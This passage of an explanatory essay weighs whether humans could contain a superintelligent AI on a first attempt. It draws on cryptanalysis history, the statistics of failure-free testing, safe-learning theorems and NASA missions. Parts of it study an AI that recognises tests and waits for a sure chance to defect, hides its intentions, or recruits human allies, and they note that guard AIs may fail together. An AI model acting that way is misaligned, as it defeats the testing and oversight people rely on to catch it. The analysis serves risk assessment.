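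Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had recommended numbers of about 200 digits for real use, a sensible margin over the 129 digits of RSA-129. Researchers factored a 200-digit number of this kind in 2005. By 2015, anyone could factor RSA-129 in about a day for roughly $30 of rented computing.

### A code that skill cannot break

Gardner was cautious in his 1977 column. *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*, the University of Pennsylvania's short summary of it, notes that the column began with Edgar Allan Poe's claim that human ingenuity cannot devise a cipher which human ingenuity cannot solve. Poe was wrong, since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the one-time pad is unbreakable.

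The sender and receiver share a random string of letters as long as the message. The sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by an amount that the matching key letter determines, and both then destroy the key. For a message of n letters there are 26ⁿ equally likely keys, and exactly one of them turns any given message m into any given coded text c. Every message was therefore equally likely to produce what the attacker sees, and the attacker's beliefs stay as they were:

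$$P(m \mid c) = P(m)$$

Someone who intercepts six coded letters and tries every key will find one that gives ATTACK and another that gives DEFEND, with no reason to prefer either. Neither more computing power nor more intelligence helps. The margin in bits has no meaning here because there is no attack whose steps one could count.

The proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. Soviet services reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read part of the traffic. An attacker can also steal the key or talk to someone who has read the message. The proof therefore rules out breaking a properly used pad, however skilled the attacker, but skill can still help the attacker get the message in other ways.

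It would be very good to have containment with a proof like this. But the one-time pad works by giving the attacker no information, and people build AIs to get information and work from them. An AI whose output told people nothing would be useless. Proofs can also contain mistakes. AI models found an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI, according to the paper introducing CryptanalysisBench, a set of code-breaking tests for AI (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*).

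### AI codebreakers in 2026

Until July this year, people had found the best known attacks on serious codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of code.

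The AI found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, was most concerned that the attack contained no fundamentally new mathematics and only extended well-known tools. Every expert who reviewed HAWK had access to those tools. One of the AI agents working on the problem rejected the key idea as infeasible before another agent made it work.

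The same model improved the best attack of its type on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for most of the world's data. The shortened version scrambles its input seven times instead of the full ten. The table compares the losses with RSA-129.

| Code | Best attack before | Best attack after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 (1977 to 1994) | 2^107 | 2^52 | 55 |
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
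| HAWK-512 | 2^128 (design target) | at most 2^108 | at least 20 |
| AES with 7 of 10 rounds | impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical | 8 to 10 |

Aumasson (2026) gives the figures for HAWK-512 in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* and adds that its security might be as low as 81 bits. Aumasson also thought the most significant result might be that the model found no attack on full AES. Cryptographers have studied AES for 25 years, so it is reassuring, though not surprising, that it held up better than a newer design.

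HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have removed most of its efficiency advantage over its rivals, which was why they had proposed it. They withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement, although qtonicquantum, in *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, points out that they had known about the attack since June. The failure did no damage because nobody was using HAWK yet, and this is why standards bodies invite attacks on a new code before anyone depends on it.

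In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the rumours were false. Anthropic had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards meant to replace RSA. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against their weakest settings, so it is not a current threat. The review panel expects researchers to make it more efficient, but doesn't know by how much.

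The result still illustrates how a margin depends on current knowledge. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, according to which the best known attacks did not use the special structure in Kyber's mathematics. Anthropic's attack gains nothing against simpler codes without that kind of structure, which suggests that the attack exploits it.

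The panel advised organisations to use the highest security level available and to combine codes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all. Speed matters too, because an attacker can record messages today and read them when a better attack appears, even if the code has since been replaced. In *AI*, a newsletter post from 4 December, Parekh (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that America's National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses.

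AI has made less difference to factoring itself, as far as is publicly known. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number in September with Claude's help, but Claude coordinated the computers and did not discover a new method.

### What favours the cleverer side, and what favours the richer

War and code-breaking differ from board games in at least four ways that affect the size of the handicap: players can hide information, make moves that nobody has listed, invent new technology, and persuade people to change sides. titotal thought all of these favour the more intelligent party. The cases above suggest this is right about some of them and too simple about the rest.

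The cleverer side's advantage is clearest when it can make moves that nobody has listed. A rich defender can fortify every border on the map, but no budget in 1977 could have protected RSA-129 against the quadratic sieve. The defender's best response is to leave a safety margin for unknown attacks, but by definition they can't calculate how large it needs to be.

Hidden information favours whoever holds the secret. In chess, both players see the whole board, so a weaker player can't gain from concealment. A one-time pad, however, protects a defender with a secret key from a far more intelligent attacker. Intelligence helps with deceiving others and inferring secrets from small traces, but a wealthy side can also buy satellites and sensors and hire inspectors. An AGI might hide its intentions, and people might hide how they are watching it.

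New technology favours the richer side when it requires factories and long experimental programmes. Thermal sights took years of industrial work before they gave American tank crews an advantage in 1991. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the same point about fusion power. Its author expects an AGI to run imperfect simulations and then plan experiments, much as human engineers would, instead of producing a perfect design at once. But some inventions consist entirely of ideas, such as the attack on HAWK, which cost less than a single tank.

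People changing sides can matter more than anything else in the list. If 100 of the 300 soldiers in Lanchester's example join the opposing 100, the armies are equal in size and the side that began with 100 no longer needs a ninefold advantage in quality. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards and took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of many thousands of local allies. A rich side can pay people to stay loyal, while a cleverer one may be better at finding people with a grievance and making promises they believe. The cleverer side probably has the advantage here, particularly if the people it approaches don't know who they are dealing with.

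Resources also help only those who know how to use them. One of titotal's readers pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often receive large extra resources at the higher difficulty levels, and that people still beat them reliably. Those opponents play badly, so they waste part of their advantage, as a beginner wastes part of the advantage of an extra knight in chess.

### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

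In some contests, more skill makes no difference beyond a certain point. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no superintelligence could beat an opponent who had their solution to hand. Chess is probably a draw as well, but people still lose to Stockfish on equal terms because they can't find the drawing moves. A limit on skill protects the weaker side only if that side can reach it. The one-time pad is unusual in that a defender can play perfectly by following a few simple instructions.

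Chaotic systems such as the weather limit intelligence in another way, because small errors in measuring today's conditions keep growing. If errors double every D days, then a forecaster who starts with an error e and can tolerate an error E can see ahead for

$$T = D \log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measurements ten times as precise would extend the forecast by less than a week. To extend it by a year, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise, and could not get them by thinking harder. An AI that needed a long chain of events to go exactly as planned would have the same difficulty.

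But a planner rarely needs to predict everything at the start. Few people could calculate the path of a riderless bicycle, but almost anyone can learn to ride a bicycle, because riders correct their course as they go. An AI could likewise revise its plan as events unfolded, unless people limited how often it could act or how much it could observe. Chaos therefore protects better against a plan that has to run unattended than against an opponent who can keep responding.

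Physical law is another limit, so according to the Effective Altruism Forum post quoted above, even a superintelligence's power plants and transport networks would probably look familiar. The post also uses chess as evidence that superintelligence is not omnipotence. AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and the post estimated that losing its queen would reduce it to the level of a player rated about 1500. That estimate now looks too low, given how well engines trained for odds games have since played without a queen. A reply to the post drew the opposite lesson from games, arguing that skill brings a larger advantage as they get richer, from noughts and crosses through chess to Go.

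titotal's example of a physical limit is that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" heading for one's server farm. This is true once the missile is in the air. A reader answered that the AI might be the one to launch it, leaving people no time to think.

RSA-129 shows that a code can be broken even when a physical limit on computers holds. In 1994, the machine Rivest had imagined was still barely within reach of the best hardware engineers could conceive of, so he had not underestimated computers. Volunteers decrypted the message on ordinary workstations because doing so took far fewer operations than he had thought.

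## What statistics and learning theory say about a record without failures

Cryptographers trust AES partly because people have attacked it for 25 years without breaking it. Developers who want to rely on a contained AI would like a similar record, such as 1,000 trials in which the AI could have broken the rules and never did. It is easy to calculate how low a failure rate such a record supports, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situation people worry about. An AI that works against its developers can make that assumption false.

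### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each trial with the same probability p, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is very unlikely, so a clean record counts against large values of p. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

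$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%, or about one failure in 333 trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The true rate may be zero, far below the bound, or close to it. A system that fails on average once in 400 trials would still have about an 8% chance of producing the same clean record. The bound also falls slowly as clean trials accumulate, so testers would need three million of them to support a claim of at most one failure in a million.

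### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour in civil airliners. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

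Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see a system this reliable fail. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
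| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A requirement of one failure in 10⁹ hours is ten times less strict, but a single copy that just met it would still run for 114,155 years, on average, before failing. By the rule of three, testers would need about three times as long without a failure to be 95% confident that the system met the requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a period of perfect operation. They started from a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is then

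$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only one chance in eleven of running for another 10,000. To have an even chance of running for another 10⁹ hours, it would need to have already run for 10⁹ hours without failing. Any greater confidence has to come from what the testers believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000, must more or less believe it will last a million hours before testing starts.

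Testers who repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement can still face impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth, with each repair cutting the failure rate to about a quarter on average. At that pace, 23 repairs would be enough, but the twenty-third fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

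The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair usually improves reliability less than the one before. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time again. By the same reasoning, developers who retrain an AI after a failed trial can't simply add the old version's trials without failures to the new version's record.

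Another idea is to have separate teams each write a version of a program and then use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in 10¹². At one run per second, the system then has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing within an hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that this chance is between zero and about 1%.

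Experiments suggest that different versions of a program don't fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than independent ones would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Several AIs that guard another AI could also tend to fail together, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways.

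Testers may not notice this for a long time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen. They might then conclude that the versions were independent, and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

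Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and thought their basic message still held. Requirements had become stricter in some fields. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. Faster computers allowed far more simulated testing, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the method of checking the answers could be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

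The number of trials is unlikely to be the main obstacle for AI. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely pay for more than ten copies of a flight computer, but developers can run enormous numbers of copies of an AI. Ten million copies would complete 10⁹ hours of operation in just over four days. Developers facing a critical try might also accept a failure rate of one in 1,000, and showing that takes only 3,000 trials without a failure.

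### A system that chooses when to fail

A bigger obstacle is that the trials may not resemble the real case. Littlewood and Strigini warned that predictions from tests work only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs in use. Even ordinary software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If a system fails k times as often in real use as in trials, the upper bound on its real failure rate becomes

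$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{3k}{n}$$

With k = 10, for example, 1,000 clean trials support a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%. That bound is still useful if someone knows k. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to calculate k even for ordinary programs, because nobody knew how to measure how much more demanding one environment was than another.

An AI that waits for a real opportunity, like the dishonest borrower in Yudkowsky's example, fails only in real use, which makes k infinite. Some current models already show signs of recognising tests. No value of n would be large enough for an AI that recognised them perfectly.

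A small example shows what developers can still learn. Suppose they consider three possibilities before testing an AI:

- It is safe and will never fail (45%).
- It is faulty and fails at random, at a fixed rate. They have no idea what the rate is, so every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (45%).
- It is waiting for a sure win and will behave perfectly until it sees one (10%).

Bayes' rule tells them to multiply each probability by the chance that the AI would produce the record they saw, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A safe AI and a waiting one both produce a clean record with certainty, so their multiplier is 1. For the faulty AI, the multiplier is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all possible rates:

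$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After 1,000 clean trials, the three weights are 0.45, 0.45/1001 (about 0.00045) and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.55, gives the last row of the table. The final column shows the chance of disaster if people then rely on the AI in a single critical try, assuming that the waiting AI wins and that any failure by the faulty one is a disaster.

| Clean trials | Safe | Faulty | Waiting | Chance of disaster |
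|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 76.2% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 81.8% | 0.08% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The trials nearly rule out the possibility that the AI is faulty, but it is still 4.5 times as likely to be safe as to be waiting, the same ratio as at the start. The developers are right to be more confident that the AI is safe and to nearly double the probability that it is waiting, because most of the probability they gave to a faulty AI shifts to the other two possibilities.

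Most of the benefit comes from the first ten trials, and further clean trials slightly raise the chance of disaster. A faulty AI that has passed ten trials probably fails less than one time in ten, so it is safer to rely on once than an AI with an 18% chance of waiting for a sure win. As more clean trials rule out a faulty AI, the average risk rises towards 18%.

The example is pessimistic because it assumes that the waiting AI never makes a mistake. Suppose that in each trial it has a 0.1% chance of mistaking the test for a real opportunity and revealing itself. It has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without doing so, and the final probability that the AI is waiting falls from 18% to about 7.5%. If the chance of a mistake is 1% per trial, that probability falls to about one in 100,000. Realistic trials can therefore be very informative even if they fool the AI only occasionally.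 But this calculation assumes that each trial has an independent chance of fooling the AI. If the same telltale sign appears in every trial, an AI that notices it once will probably notice it every time.

The answer also depends heavily on the 10% that the developers started with. If they had assigned the waiting AI a probability of 1% and split the rest equally, its probability would end at about 2%. They can't learn which starting figure was right from trials that the AI recognises, however many they run, so they need other evidence, for example about how the training works or what happens inside the AI.

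In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini drew a related distinction between showing that a system rarely fails and showing that it has no faults. They called the probability that a system has no faults its "probability of perfection", and thought good engineering practice was evidence for perfection. In the example, only that kind of evidence could distinguish the safe AI from the waiting one.

### How small risks add up

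If people face a series of critical tries, as Kokotajlo expects, even small risks add up. With 50 independent tries and a 1% risk on each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

To keep the total risk at 1%, they would have to reduce the risk of each try to about 0.02%. By the rule of three, they would need around 15,000 trials without a failure before each try to support that figure. Butler and Finelli use the same formula relating the risk per try to the total risk for flight software. A program that handles ten inputs per second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours, so keeping the chance of failure for the whole mission to one in a billion requires a failure rate of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

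The 39% figure assumes that the 50 risks are independent. At the other extreme, they could all have the same cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a training method always produces AIs that wait for an opportunity, and otherwise it never does. If people use that method 50 times, the chance of a failure is still 1%, because either every try is dangerous or none is. So although correlation between safeguards is bad for people, correlation between successive tries is good for them, because surviving the first try is then evidence about the next.

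People may also become better at this as they go. If the first try has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many tries there are. But if the risk falls more slowly, to a half of its original value on the second try, a third on the third, a quarter on the fourth and so on, the total reaches only about 4.4% after 50 tries but keeps growing, and failure is eventually certain. Making each generation of AI safer than the last is therefore not enough unless the risks shrink quickly enough that their sum stays small.

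### Whether survivors underestimate risk

A history of survival may also be misleading because nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) discusses asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions, whose probability people estimate from how often they have happened. It argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of such catastrophes because of this effect.

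Suppose the inhabitants of a planet think their risk of extinction per century is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and they know of ten centuries without extinction. Under either hypothesis, anyone alive to look at the record would find no extinction in it. So it seems that they can't use the record to choose between the two, and that they would be wrong to feel reassured.

The usual reply is that their survival is evidence too. With a risk of 1% per century, they had a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries. With a risk of 50% per century, they had a chance of about 0.1%. Their survival therefore favours the lower risk by more than 900 to 1, as an ordinary statistician would have concluded from the record without failures. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that selection bias affects estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record.

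The disagreement makes little difference to estimates of the danger from AI. People have survived every AI they have built so far, but most of those AIs could not have taken over if they had tried. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, we can learn very little from this record about an AI that could.

### Learning when a mistake is final

titotal's father could play without a rook the next evening because a lost game of chess had no lasting effect. Most mathematical theories of learning rely on something similar. They assume either that the learner can recover from any mistake or that someone returns it to the starting position after each attempt.

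Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example of what goes wrong without these assumptions, which amounts to a choice between two unlabelled buttons. One gives a reward with every press. The other leads to a state with no rewards and no way out, which Kosoy calls a trap. Suppose a learner has to press one, and its rule presses the left button first with probability q. If the left button leads to the trap, the learner survives with probability 1 − q. If the right button does, it survives with probability q. One of these probabilities is at most one half, so no rule can guarantee a better than even chance of survival.

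Tossing a coin works as well as any other method, and greater intelligence doesn't help people or machines because they have nothing to reason from. Kosoy points out that standard algorithms do even worse over time, because they try actions at random to learn and so eventually enter every trap they come across.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a more general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents guaranteed, in any environment that a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This guarantee looks modest, since even an agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy it when nothing better is possible from inside the trap. Yet any such agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They regard the second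 outcome as incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself must have lost a great deal of its freedom to act.

The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some course of action 100 times with bad results and then gives up. There is a possible environment that looks identical so far but in which the 101st attempt leads to the greatest possible reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it can't give up. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most

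$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

This approaches zero as N grows. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot get nearly maximal rewards forever in its real environment, because an agent that had found a way to do so could stop exploring.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. A sensible agent has to leave some questions like this unanswered, and Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that weighs probabilities may do so. In their example, a safe action always gives half a point, while another gives nothing until some unknown time and a full point from then on. There is also a 50% chance that the second action will never give anything. Trying it at the start is worthwhile. But if it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will has fallen to about 1%,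 and the agent does better to stop trying, accepting that it may miss something good.

Experiments with simulated learners show a similar problem. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares methods that learn without resets, including several that try to learn to undo their mistakes. They failed when a task contained states from which no action could escape, but never became stuck in matching tasks where escape was possible. One method that planned with a learned model of its surroundings eventually found a route past the danger, but it too had become trapped while it was still exploring, which would have ended a critical try.

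### Asking someone who already knows

The learner with two buttons could survive by asking someone who knows which button is fatal. Several researchers have worked out how much help a learner needs and what the helper must be like.

In Kosoy's version, the learner can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it hands over the decision. Kosoy proved that such a learner's average loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, approaches zero as the learner plans over longer periods. If the period becomes 10,000 times longer, the guaranteed maximum average loss falls to a tenth, while the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold.

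The advisor doesn't have to be very good, but must never enter a trap and must have at least some chance of taking the best action in each situation. The proof also requires a finite number of possible situations and a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Eventually it performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever defers. Mentee can cope with a much wider range of environments than Kosoy's learner, but it has to weigh every environment that a computer could simulate, so programmers can only approximate it. People also have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they want to avoid. Cohen and colleagues add that mentors may avoid some dangerous actions only because they are complicated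 and unfamiliar. The mentor might then not recognise the danger if an AI proposed one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measured success by the chance of never having a catastrophe. If μₜ is the chance of getting through step t safely, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of surviving all T steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

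This standard requires the total risk compared with the mentor's to approach zero. It is much stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per step approaches zero.

The paper's first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks for help in only a shrinking fraction of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, so that what the mentor does in one group gives no information about the others. The learner never asks about most groups, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but with so many of them the chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero.

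Their second result is positive and needs two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. And an action the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, which they call local generalization. The learner follows its best guess about the mentor's behaviour in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, both its extra risk and the fraction of cases in which it asks approach zero.

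The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. Halving the limit on the extra risk takes about eight times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and about two million times as many if it takes ten numbers, which is very few for describing the real world.

The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could earn high rewards, rather than merely survive, when actions are irreversible and it has only one attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions. Their learner starts with no knowledge of its environment, and the number of possible situations can be infinite. This improves on Kosoy's result, which relies on a finite number of situations, so that a learner with enough time could ask about every one.

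In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied a learner that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing, which is always safe but teaches it nothing. The learner starts with a way of acting that works in familiar situations, and it assumes that results change only gradually as situations become less familiar. They proved that it can learn if it acts only when the situation isn't too unfamiliar and the evidence doesn't already show that acting would be harmful. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can explore safely, and the learner's best choice is to do nothing every time.

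To succeed at a critical try, people likewise need some knowledge that doesn't come from making the fatal mistake, and these proofs give fairly specific conditions that would be enough. Local generalization is a precise form of the assumption that lessons transfer, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. The mentor is harder to supply, because nobody has ever contained a superintelligence. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for some high-stakes use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use altogether. For a superintelligence, that would protect people only if every developer able to build one avoided doing so.

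## Engineering projects that had to work the first time

Engineers regularly build things they can't fully test beforehand, such as spacecraft that nobody can repair after launch. They rely on physics, tests of separate parts, and similar earlier projects. Comparing the projects that failed with those that succeeded shows what people would need to contain an AI without a full trial.

### Two losses at Mars

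*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses two NASA missions to argue that careful preparation often isn't enough. The first is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. By 1982 its batteries were losing capacity, so engineers radioed new instructions for discharging them and permanently lost contact with the lander. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that these instructions overwrote the part of its memory that told the main antenna how to point at Earth.

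Viking 1's backups did not help against this mistake. One of its two radio receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. Ten months earlier, engineers had added a program that would make the lander start transmitting by itself if it received nothing for about two months. The program protected the mission against losing the second receiver, but it relied on the same antenna and pointing instructions. Engineers spent four months calculating where the antenna was probably pointing and sending commands at high power. In April 1983, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* announced that contact was probably impossible.

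Yudkowsky's account mostly matches NASA's records. He writes that the antenna lost its aim at the orbiter, but controllers had switched the orbiter off in 1980, and the antenna pointed at Earth. He dates the faulty command to 11 November 1982, as NASA's mission page does, while Mudgway gives 19 November. These discrepancies don't affect his main point that a system for correcting mistakes can be disabled by a mistake. Viking 1 was still a great success. According to The Planetary Society's *Viking 1 and 2, NASA’s first Mars landers*, NASA had planned for the lander to work for 90 days, and it lasted about 25 times as long.

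NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, eleven months after launch and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In Yudkowsky's account, fuel and oxidizer vapour leaked through a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) puts the failure earlier, while the spacecraft was pressurising its fuel tanks. Engineers had switched off the transmitter for those minutes to protect it from shock, so nobody has any data from the failure. The board considered about 60 possible causes and could not prove any of them. It thought the most probable was that oxidizer had leaked through two valves, met the fuel in a narrow pipe and burst the pipe.

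No test on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity, which is the lesson Yudkowsky draws, but the board's findings suggest that much simpler tests could have revealed the danger. The valves had a good record on satellites orbiting Earth, where a slow leak didn't matter. After the loss, engineers tested valves of the same types for up to about 300 hours. From the results, they estimated that one or two grams of oxidizer could have leaked during the flight even if both valves worked normally. A few tenths of a gram in the wrong pipe would have been a serious concern.

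NASA had planned a cheap mission using a proven satellite design, then changed the design so much that the earlier record no longer applied. The board called this kind of mistake the "heritage trap". It also found too little testing of the spacecraft as a whole. People could have discovered the problem beforehand if they had thought to test whether the earlier record still applied, but it is much easier to know which assumption to test after a loss.

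### How Apollo 11 got to the Moon

The moon landing, Carlsmith's example of getting something difficult right the first time, followed a long series of partial trials. First, five of NASA's seven robotic Surveyor landers reached the surface safely and showed that it could bear a spacecraft's weight. NASA then tested the rocket and the spacecraft in stages.

| Flight | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
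| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | The complete Saturn V rocket, without a crew |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | The lunar module in Earth orbit, without a crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | A second Saturn V, with serious engine trouble |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | A crew in the main spacecraft, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | A crew in orbit around the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | A crew flying the lunar module in Earth orbit |
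| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | The lunar module about 15 km above the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | The last 15 km down, the landing and the take-off |

By July 1969, only the item in the last row of the table was new. The programme had also failed badly. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and on Apollo 6 two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. NASA could learn from both failures because neither ended the programme.

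The crew and controllers also practised on simulators. In a simulated landing less than two weeks before the launch, the controllers didn't recognise a computer alarm and wrongly called off the landing. They then listed every such alarm and what to do about it. During the real descent, the overloaded computer gave alarms of the same kind, and the controllers knew within seconds that it was safe to continue.

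To take off from the Moon, the astronauts depended on a single engine with no backup. Its designers made it as simple as they could. It burned two chemicals that ignite on contact, and gas pressure pushed them into the combustion chamber, so the engine needed no spark or pumps.

Neil Armstrong later said he had thought Apollo 11 had about a 50% chance of landing and about a 90% chance of getting home safely. The landing was not a critical try, because the crew could have flown back up after most of the likely failures, and NASA was already preparing Apollo 12.

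### How the James Webb telescope unfolded

The James Webb Space Telescope had no such series of trial flights. It was too big for its rocket, so it had to fold up for launch and unfold in space, too far away for a repair crew to reach. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) lists 344 single points of failure, parts whose failure would probably have ended the $10 billion mission. These involved 178 release devices, 107 of which held the folded sunshield in place.

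The supplier's estimate of the devices' reliability turned out to be incomplete, and one device failed during testing in 2019. After a redesign, the engineers put the chance that a device would work at between 0.9994 and 0.9996, depending on its type. If the devices fail independently, the chance that all 178 work is between

$$0.9994^{178} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9996^{178} \approx 0.93$$

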